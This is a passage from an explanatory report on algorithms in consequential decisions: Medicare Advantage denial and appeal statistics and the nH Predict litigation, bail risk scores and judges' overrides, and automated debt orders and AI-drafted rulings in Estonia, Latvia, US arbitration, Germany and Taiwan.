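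The hip patient can get a faster appeal because her insurer is ending a stay that it had been paying for. The insurer must give her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which lists the date payment will stop and the steps for appealing. Her first appeal can go straight to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body whose physicians review such cases for Medicare within days. A patient whose insurer never approved the stay has to appeal to the insurer first.

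### What happened to 4.1 million denials

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

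Insurers received about 470,000 appeals of their 4.1 million refusals (11.5 percent), and about 380,000 of those appeals (80.7 percent) succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed about 9 percent of all refusals and upheld about 2 percent on appeal. Nobody appealed the other 88.5 percent.

Appeal and overturn rates vary widely among insurers. Patients at CVS Health appealed 19.9 percent of denials, compared with 1.6 percent at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan. Kaiser overturned 51 percent of appealed denials, which is less than 1 percent of all its denials. Centene overturned 95.5 percent of appealed denials and had the second-highest denial rate in the comparison, at 12.3 percent, behind UnitedHealth Group's 12.8 percent.

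KFF's later analysis gives 2025 figures for three insurance markets. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines how 19 Medicare Advantage organisations decided requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024.

| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned |
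|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, six large insurers | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025, large insurers | 14% | Not reported | 47% |
| ACA marketplace, 2025, eight large insurers | 18% | Not reported | 43% |
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024, 19 organisations | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The 2024 and 2025 success rates for Medicare Advantage appeals aren't comparable, so the lower 2025 rate doesn't show that appeals became less successful. The 2024 figures cover the whole market and count every request. For 2025, KFF collected percentages from the websites of six insurers with 69 percent of the members, and the figures in the table cover only standard requests, not urgent ones. Most insurers didn't publish the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer by its membership. An insurer with a million members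 and 50 appeals therefore counts as much as one with a million members and 5,000 appeals.

The inspector general's figures on nursing-facility admission are closer to the hip patient's situation. Insurers reversed about 17 percent of all such refusals, nearly twice the share for prior authorization in general. The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary and the maker of nH Predict, handled half of the requests. It refused 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers overturned 97 percent of them.

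The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed, and questioned whether contractors were getting enough training and oversight. This seems right, since 97 percent is very hard to explain if the first reviews were careful. But the report didn't attribute the denials to AI. It also covered decisions about admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit over nH Predict concerns decisions to end a stay.

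### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Because patients choose whether to appeal, insurers with very different error rates can have the same overturn rate. Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests, and the first is wrong in 100 cases and the second in 900. At each insurer, 90 of the wrongly denied patients appeal, along with ten of the rightly denied ones. If every appeal reaches the right answer, both insurers have an overturn rate of 90 percent.

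The same uncertainty affects the real figures for 2024. Insurers were wrong in about 9 percent of refusals if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, and in about 98 percent if all of those refusals were mistaken. The true error rate is surely somewhere between, but the overturn rate doesn't show where. Patients with strong cases and persistent doctors are probably more likely to appeal, which would push the overturn rate above the true error rate. But some people with excellent cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

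A denial can be correct on the information available and still be reversed later. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor supplied later. If the hip patient's facility forgot to send the therapist's measurements and the insurer paid as soon as it received them, the reversal would be the result of poor record sharing. The patient would still have waited for care she needed, and under a better process the insurer would have asked for the missing measurements before refusing.

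Reviewers' incentives can also affect whether they overturn a denial. KFF reports the inspector general's suggestion that Medicare Advantage insurers may review appeals more carefully because an outside reviewer automatically checks any denial they uphold. That may partly explain why they overturn a larger share of appealed denials than insurers in the other two markets. If so, their higher rate partly reflects more careful review, not just worse initial decisions.

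Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorization for far fewer services than Medicare Advantage does. Its reviewers refused 27.6 percent of requests in 2022, and first-level appeals overturned only 28.7 percent of the refusals that patients or providers challenged. The overturn rate ranged from 22.2 percent for certain outpatient procedures to 63.9 percent for medical equipment and supplies. Insurers' public figures for Medicare Advantage don't show such differences because they combine all services except drugs.

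Finally, the figures don't record whether software played any part in the denials. A high overturn rate could come from a bad model, a rushed physician who never saw a model's output, or a lost fax. To measure the software's error rate, independent physicians would have to review a random sample of its cases, deciding each from the full file without seeing the software's recommendation. The sample should include denials that nobody appealed, and also approvals, because a sample of denials alone would miss requests the software wrongly approved.

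Better data may become available. CMS has begun a voluntary pilot to collect figures by type of service, which it intends to make compulsory from 2027. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on every request, including which contractor handled it. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of technology such as AI. Those figures would identify the refusals that involved AI, but someone would still have to check whether those refusals were right.

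### The 90 percent claim against UnitedHealth

The 90 percent error rate alleged in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a Minnesota class action, is probably the most famous figure on AI in health insurance. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs blame the decision to stop paying on an algorithm called nH Predict.

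According to the newsletter, the 90 percent is the share of challenged refusals that were later reversed. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Multiplying the two gives 0.18 percent, so the known reversals amount to fewer than two in every 1,000 refusals. These figures don't show whether the model was wrong about most of the other patients or very few.

The complaint's appeal rate of 0.2 percent is doubtful for these patients. The inspector general found that people appealed 18 percent of refused nursing-facility admissions. Refusing admission is a different decision from ending a stay, but such a large gap suggests that the complaint's figure describes some other group. If more patients appealed than the complaint alleges, the reversals would be better evidence about the refusals as a whole, though they still would not measure the model.

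Other evidence in the case reveals more about the model's influence. According to the newsletter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted, and employees who missed it risked discipline. For an average stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. A physician or care coordinator under that target would have had little room to disagree with the prediction, however carefully they read the file. The *Order* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on the evidence in the case also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the software contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase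 can't be attributed to the software alone.

UnitedHealth told the court that the lawsuit relies on a "faulty premise", namely that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It had earlier asked the court to limit the first stage of the case to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all of the allegations but admits that medical records show Lokken's fractures, that appeals were submitted for him, and that his plan didn't cover the services he received after the refusal.

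### What the court will decide

The court has dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two go ahead, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to deal in good faith. Both rest on UnitedHealthcare's promise, in the document describing each member's coverage, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The surviving claims therefore depend on who made the decisions rather than whether the decisions were right. A decision by nH Predict might break the promise even if it was correct, while a physician's wrong decision may not if the physician considered Lokken's case properly. So the 90 percent figure, even if accurate, has little direct bearing on these claims, but the 1 percent target could be important evidence.

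In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, why the company built it, and whether it designed the tool to take over physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about patients' care. But it may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. The patients can investigate how employees used the predictions, but they won't be able to run the model on Lokken's details and see what changes.

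One of the patients' theories in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is that members overpaid for their plans because they were promised decisions by clinicians and got decisions by software. Under this theory, the patients probably wouldn't have to prove that each refusal was medically wrong. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages that amount to changing a price approved by a regulator. The patients objected that the company had raised this defence too late.

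The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, allowed the defence at a hearing on 1 September. Elkins also gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the later stages (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Those dates will probably be later than the ones in Elkins's May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), which gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for approval to sue on behalf of all affected members. That order called for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, more than five years after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's care.

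## How judges depart from risk scores in bail and sentencing

Bail judges in the United States can ignore a risk score, and they often do, either to release a defendant or to hold one. They have no target to meet, unlike NaviHealth's employees, who reportedly risked discipline if patients' stays differed from the software's prediction. Courts record what defendants do after release, so researchers know more about overrides in bail than in emergency triage.

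### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that dozens of American jurisdictions use soon after an arrest. It estimates how likely a released defendant is to miss court, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for violence. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development.

*How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the project that promotes the tool, lists nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before then, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not among them.

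Each of the three estimates uses some of these factors, with its own weights. Suppose police arrest a 23-year-old man for shoplifting while another charge against him is pending. For the risk of missing court, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for an old conviction and two for a hearing he missed last year. His four points convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The new-arrest score uses the same scale but seven factors, and the violence estimate is a yes-or-no flag.

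APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by hand, to avoid mistakes, and requires every report to show the nine factors beside the three scores. A defendant's lawyer can then check the arithmetic, which Eric Loomis could not do with COMPAS, the tool used in his sentencing. But the PSA counts a missed hearing even if the defendant was in hospital that day.

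The scores don't include a recommendation. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local courts, prosecutors and public defenders together decide on a table that matches scores to release conditions. A score of 4 could mean regular check-ins in one county and cash bail in another.

The judge also reads a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and may follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it. The judge mainly chooses between cash bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail, and release on a promise to return. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied four Utah counties where a judge makes the first decision from the file alone, with no defendant or lawyer present.

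A later hearing can change that decision. The man's lawyer would typically ask for a review of bail and bring the hospital record. In Wisconsin, defendants who are still in jail 72 hours after their first appearance because they can't meet the conditions are entitled to a review if they apply. A judge who keeps the conditions must give reasons on the record. In federal court, a judge can reopen a detention hearing if important new information emerges, and the defendant can also ask a higher judge to review the order. In each of these proceedings, the man is challenging the judge's decision, so he doesn't have to prove that the software was wrong.

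### What Kentucky's judges did with a recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants for risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In 2011 the state made the assessment mandatory and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, and her 2018 brief with Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society reports that the release rate for these defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

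Judges also responded differently across the state. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson's finding that, before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than urban and suburban ones to be in jail awaiting trial. The gap then closed and reversed, partly because rural areas responded more. Elsewhere the release rate fell from about 70 percent in January 2010 to 55 percent in January 2016. The reform clearly didn't prevent that fall, but many things can change in six years, so the figures don't show that the reform caused it.

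Most Black Kentuckians live in cities, so a stronger response in rural areas could widen the statewide racial gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. But a 2019 paper by the economist Alex Albright, described in The Intercept (2020), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

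Some of this difference could reflect real differences in risk, because a moderate score covers a range of people and judges see facts that the score leaves out. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* explains that researchers can't resolve this question by comparing release rates, because they don't observe each person's potential for misconduct. A study of Fulton County, Georgia, that APPR cites found no evidence that the PSA worsened racial bias in prediction, but testing the tool alone would miss any bias in judges' overrides.

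In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of Kentucky's recommendations from that of its scores. Judges already had the scores, and the reform added a lenient recommendation in some cases but not others. The recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, though it gave judges no new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging for judges, who can point to it if a defendant they released commits a crime. The result is compatible with the small overall effect Stevenson found, because it is a relative increase and applies only to cases near the cut-off.

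Kentucky has also tried releasing some low-level arrestees automatically, with no bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that this reduced total hours in detention by 43 percent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. The estimated 0.7-point rise in rearrests was too small to distinguish from no change.

### The outcomes nobody sees

To find out whether an override was right, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it. Court records show whether a released defendant returned to court, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

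Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them get into trouble, a rate of 15 percent. The software would also release 80, but only 70 of them are people the judge released, and nine of those 70 get into trouble. The judge jails the other ten, so we don't know how many of them would have gotten into trouble if released. The software's total could be anything from nine to 19, a rate of 11 to 24 percent, which could be better or worse than the judge's.

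The missing outcomes affect the software as well as its evaluation, because developers train it on past cases. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes how they leave developers without a correct answer for many defendants.

Randomization can partly fill the gap. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants, so the people the lenient judge releases provide evidence about those the strict judge jails. Alternatively, researchers can show the score to judges in a random half of cases and compare the two halves.

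### Showing the score in half the cases

From 2017 to 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, showed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to commissioners, the court officers who set bail, only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and their colleagues then compared the two groups of cases.

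This design can show whether seeing the score changed the number of wrong decisions, but not how many there were. Suppose that without the score, 60 of every 100 defendants go free and behave, and 15 go free and commit a crime. With the score, 62 go free and behave, and 16 go free and commit a crime. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released, so the two extra people who go free and behave mean two fewer who face bail unnecessarily. Together with the one additional harmful release, that makes one fewer error per 100 defendants, whatever the total number of errors.

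*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,891 Dane County cases and found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly improve commissioners' decisions. It also estimated that following the PSA alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioners, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved if released. A large language model tested in 2024 also did worse than the commissioners.

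Imai and colleagues report a similar experiment with 9,855 cases in Utah. The table gives the percentage of all cases in each group.

| Judge and tool compared | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour release without cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Neither favours it | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
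| Judge is more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge is harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produced harsher recommendations than commissioners' decisions in Wisconsin and far more lenient ones than judges' decisions in Utah. Local recommendation tables and judges both differ, so an override can make the outcome either more lenient or harsher. When the PSA favoured release in Utah, judges set cash bail about 80 percent of the time if they couldn't see the assessment and about 72 percent of the time if they could.

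*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final Dane County results. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the commissioner released 45 percent without cash bail when the score was shown and 58 percent when it was hidden. Showing scores made no significant difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. About 28 percent of defendants whose scores were shown faced new criminal charges or arrests, compared with 27 percent of those whose scores were hidden.

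The researchers suggest two reasons: the PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants.

A risk score doesn't predict how bail would change a defendant's behavior. A score of 4 suggests that the 23-year-old might miss court if released, but not whether making him pay $500 would bring him back. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would also predict what defendants would do under bail. These would distinguish people whose crimes bail would prevent from those who would commit no crime either way, those who would reoffend either way, and those whom bail would push into crime. The right decision would then also depend on how much harm bail does. In Utah, decisions made with the PSA looked better as the researchers gave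 that harm more weight, because judges without the PSA were harsher.

The Dane County trial has weaknesses too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to examine how judges' behaviour could skew the trial's estimates. The same commissioners handled cases with and without scores, so what they learned from the scores in one case might have influenced them in the next. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score when the commissioner did, and may have changed their arguments.

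### Comparing judges who get similar cases

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the near-random assignment of judges to study 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own scoring tool recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

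A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends may be accepting more risk rather than predicting it badly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the judge had released the 85 percent with the lowest scores.

To fill in the missing outcomes, the researchers looked at all defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. This required little extrapolation because some judges already released nearly everyone with low scores. Without using the random assignment, the researchers could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

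Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the risk tool when they overrode it, while the remaining 10 percent did better. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people by lottery, though the plausible range for that figure is wide, from roughly 41 to 97 percent. The version for the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same main results.

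The better judges made overrides about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, treats the evidence on what the better judges did differently as only suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample.

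These results differ from those in Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the humans, but the studies measured different things. The Dane County study evaluated the PSA's recommendations as given, including all the unnecessary cash bail. Angelova and colleagues set their tool to release the same share of defendants as each judge, so it couldn't do worse by being too strict. A score can rank defendants better than most judges do and still be paired with a recommendation table that would send too many of them to jail. The studies also covered different tools and courts.

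### Information, mercy and inconsistency

The 23-year-old's case illustrates the argument for discretion, because a judge who believes the hospital record knows something important that the score omits. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have used this kind of information well, and they also tended to release white and non-white defendants with similar potential for misconduct at more similar rates. Requiring every judge to follow the tool would have eliminated these benefits.

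A judge may also have good reasons, unrelated to prediction, for departing from a risk score. The law in the mid-Atlantic city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues could reasonably evaluate them on that basis. But sentencing has several purposes, including punishment in proportion to blame. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, yet courts have long treated it as a reason for a shorter sentence. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence despite a high score may fully understand the risk.

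*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges in Virginia changed their sentences when the state introduced risk scores but relied on the scores less over time. The judges also took account of age, gender and race. A count of overrides does not distinguish leniency for young defendants, which has a respectable justification, from leniency based on race, which does not. Another study of Virginia, *Judging Risk*, found that judges varied greatly in how they used the scores, so a defendant's sentence could depend on which judge heard the case.

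The evidence against unrestricted discretion in bail is fairly strong, at least in that one city. Most judges there had extra information and made worse predictions with it. That supports training judges, or limiting overrides by those who repeatedly do badly, more than removing judges altogether. Any limit would need plenty of data, because the researchers could estimate the share of weak judges much more reliably than they could identify individual ones.

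### When agreement means deference

In Dane County, commissioners who saw the PSA agreed with it in 75.5 percent of cases, and those who didn't see it agreed in 69.9 percent. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the score and isn't evidence of deference to it.

A judge and a risk score can reach the same answer independently, as can a nurse and a triage tool. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that judges under time pressure may naturally reason by rules, and cites British research in which bail decisions were consistent with checking a few cues in a fixed order.

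A sudden change in the release rate at a cut-off is better evidence that the tool influences judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the tool's recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants' risk also rose somewhat at that point, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

Judges can also follow a recommendation without believing it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct barely changed. This fits Albright's idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame.

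### Requiring written reasons

A common proposal is to require judges to explain in writing why they overrode a score. Under Kentucky's reform, judges had to give a reason, but a few words were enough, and they kept setting money bail. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommends clearer override procedures and monitoring of how overrides affect decisions.

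A rule that applies only to overrides makes it easier to agree with the tool than to depart from it. In Utah, where judges are harsher than the PSA, such a rule would probably reduce cash bail. It could increase cash bail in Dane County, because commissioners would have to justify their leniency. An extra step also doesn't necessarily balance overrides between leniency and harshness. Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city needed a supervisor's approval to recommend departing from the tool, and nearly all the departures they recommended were towards detention.

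A fairer rule would require reasons whenever a judge's decision keeps someone in jail, whether or not the score supports it. Federal judges already have to give written reasons when they order detention before trial. Giving reasons would take time in courts where hearings last less than five minutes, and some judges would fall back on stock phrases. A judge is also unlikely to write down that race influenced the decision, so a court would still have to compare overrides across many defendants to detect that influence.

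The effect of written reasons on accuracy is unknown because neither the randomized trials nor the comparison of judges tested it. Written reasons would still help a defendant who asks for another hearing. If the judge writes that the 23-year-old must pay bail because he missed court last year, his lawyer knows to bring the hospital record explaining his absence.

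## Automated rulings with a human judge on appeal

A judge decides every bail case, whatever the risk score, but in some debt cases a judge reviews the claim only if the debtor objects. In Estonia, for example, a lender can file a claim online, and if the customer ignores the court's letter, software produces an order that has the force of a judgment.

Other court software leaves more to people. Some programs draft a ruling for a judge or arbitrator to edit and sign. Others, such as Salme, which transcribes Estonian hearings, only prepare the file. Salme is about 92 percent accurate, and clerks correct its text, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026). A transcription error can still harm someone, but the judge heard the witness and the court keeps a recording. When software issues the order itself, the person who has to pay may be the only one able to notice a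 mistake.

### How an Estonian payment order works

Suppose a man in Tartu borrowed €600 from an online lender and stopped paying. The lender wants the €600 plus €500 in interest and fees. It can sue him in the ordinary way or use a faster procedure called a payment order, which the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* describes.

The lender must file the petition electronically. The claim must arise from a private-law relationship, usually a contract, and the debt must already be due. The total can't exceed €8,000, and the interest and fees can't exceed the main debt. The lender briefly describes the facts and the evidence it could produce in a lawsuit, but doesn't have to attach the loan agreement or any other document. All petitions in the country go to one department of Pärnu County Court, which has ten working days to decide on them, according to Baltic News' *Payday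 lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*.

If the petition meets the requirements, the court sends the man a proposal for payment. He has 15 days to respond, or 30 if it reaches him abroad.

- If he pays, the court makes no order.
- If he objects, the case continues as an ordinary lawsuit, unless the lender asked in advance for it to end there.
- If he accepts part of the debt, the court orders him to pay that part and hears the dispute about the rest.
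- If he neither pays nor objects, the court orders him to pay the full amount.

The man in Tartu can object without giving reasons, and the lender must then prove its case to a judge. This is one of the easiest ways to get a human decision in this field. The hip patient's family, by contrast, had to find out what was wrong with her insurer's refusal.

Once the order exists, he has another 15 days to appeal, but only on limited grounds. If the court didn't deliver the proposal electronically or in person against a signature, he can argue that it failed to reach him in time through no fault of his own. He can also argue that a good reason beyond his control stopped him from objecting, that the case didn't qualify for the procedure, that the court seriously broke its rules, or that the claim is clearly unfounded. He has a decent appeal if the letter went to his old flat. But if he opened it,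 panicked and didn't respond, he probably has to show that the claim is clearly unfounded, and the court file may not even contain the contract.

A creditor whose petition the court refuses can't appeal, but can file again or bring an ordinary lawsuit. The tenant who mistyped a year in her deposit claim would lose some time under that rule but keep her claim.

In 2020, Estonian county courts received 45,566 payment order cases and 33,658 other civil cases, according to court figures cited by NJORD Law Firm. The country had 152 county court judges in early 2021.

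### The "robot judge" that Estonia never built

In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a robot judge for small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), and it still turns up in discussions of AI in court.

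The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the article misleading and says that the public sector had no project, or even ambition, to develop an AI judge. The ministry did plan to automate the payment order procedure further. In 2022, court officials ran this procedure with software that tracked deadlines and generated and sent all the documents. Staff still did some of the work by hand, such as checking debtors' addresses, but nobody had to sign the automatically generated documents.

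The payment order procedure dates from 2006, long before the robot judge story. The robot judge was supposed to weigh both sides' evidence, but in a payment order case usually nobody does. Kalamees and Sein (2020) describe the procedure as highly formal and very frequently used against consumers.

The Estonian judge Kai Härmand calls the process semi-automated because people still oversee matters such as jurisdiction and the delivery of documents. The courts' website didn't tell debtors that software was involved. Härmand (2023) wrote in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* that a reader could work this out only by "an educated guess". In March 2026, the Blavatnik School found that the official description still didn't mention the software explicitly.

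### Latvia removes the judge's signature

Latvia has gone further than Estonia. On 21 May 2026, its parliament, the Saeima, voted to let courts issue simple debt orders without a judge assessing the individual case (Saeima, *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated*, 2026). The change took effect on 1 July (BDO, *Legislation Newsletter*, 2026) and covers debts of up to €15,000 that a contract, invoice or similar document can prove.

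The program receives the creditor's application, looks up the debtor's registered address and sends a warning. If the debtor doesn't respond, it generates an order within seven days of the deadline and applies an electronic seal in place of a signature, according to bb.lv's *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026). It rejects the application if the debtor has died, lives abroad or has no registered address, and judges no longer have to write reasons for these rejections.

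The news site also says that neural networks have taken over debt collection, which sounds similar to the Estonian myth. The parliament describes a procedure with criteria clearly defined in law, and its announcement doesn't mention AI. According to Jauns.lv's *Latvijā tiks mainīts likums, kas ļaus ātrāk piedzīt naudu no parādniekiem*, the system doesn't assess whether the debt is justified or consider either side's evidence. The outcome depends on the formal criteria and on what the debtor does.

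Debtors may have lost very little when judges stopped handling these cases. In a January 2024 decision summarised in the Latvian Supreme Court's *Chapter 50[1]. Enforcement of Obligations according to warning procedures*, the court held that judges only had to check that the application met the formal requirements. A program can do that as well as a judge, and probably more consistently.

Legislators also extended the deadline for debtors to object from 14 days to 30 and allowed courts to correct the system's mistakes on request or on their own initiative, according to the Saeima. A registered letter could wait at the post office for up to 30 days, bb.lv reports, so the old deadline could pass before the debtor collected it. The same could happen with the new deadline if the 30 days start before the debtor collects the letter.

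Automated rulings may also be harder to enforce abroad. In an October 2025 email to Estonia's justice ministry, *Urgent* (2025), a Latvian official asked for advice because the planned decisions "would not be made by a judge or any other person" and this might cause misunderstandings. Courts in EU countries normally enforce each other's judgments without reopening them. They can refuse if a judgment clearly conflicts with public policy, or if a defendant who never appeared didn't receive the claim in time to prepare a defence. Härmand argues that a court could refuse to recognise a judgment if the AI used to make it falls short of the standards for trustworthy systems. That argument seems weaker against a program that compares dates and amounts, but the rule about defendants who never appeared covers exactly the people these programs order to pay.

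### Software that drafts and a human who signs

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. In November 2025 it introduced what it calls an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. According to the AAA, the system was trained on past construction awards and expert-labelled examples. The limit to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

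Both sides must agree to use the software. They submit their arguments, the software summarises them, and the parties comment on the summaries before it drafts an award. Mayer Brown (2025) links this comment step to a common complaint that the judge or arbitrator never properly understood the case. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and can revise or reject the analysis, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* emphasises that the same person signs the award and remains responsible for it.

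The comment stage improves on ordinary practice, in which a party usually discovers a misunderstanding only when the decision arrives. But it helps only if the human arbitrator checks the comments against the original documents. An arbitrator who sees only a summary and a finished draft is in much the same position as the insurer's physician who sees only a summary and an estimate.

The system had not issued an award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), although the association expected to extend it to other kinds of cases later that year. Both sides must agree to use the system, which probably slows its adoption, since a company that owes money has little reason to choose a faster process.

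A party who loses in arbitration has fewer options than one who loses in court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a judge can set an award aside for reasons such as fraud, an arbitrator's evident partiality or misconduct, or a decision that went beyond the arbitrator's powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law isn't enough. The arbitrator's review of the draft is therefore the main, and possibly the only, chance to catch an error.

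Frauke is a drafting tool designed for a local court in Frankfurt that hears thousands of nearly identical claims about late and cancelled flights. It extracts details from the filings, such as the flight and the length of the delay, and suggests passages from earlier judgments. The judge decides who wins, chooses the passages and signs. Passengers typically claim between €250 and €600 each, which is too little to appeal in Germany without the trial court's permission. A passenger whose judge picks the wrong passage might therefore have no way to get the mistake corrected.

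Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, presented a more ambitious tool in 2023. A language model would draft judgments in two common kinds of criminal case, drunk driving and giving fraudsters access to a bank account. The judge would check and edit the draft, choose the sentence and sign the judgment, which the defendant could appeal like any other. Lawyers and reform groups objected that busy judges might simply adopt the draft. Their worry has some force, because a draft that already explains why the defendant is guilty is harder to put aside than a number between 1 and 6.

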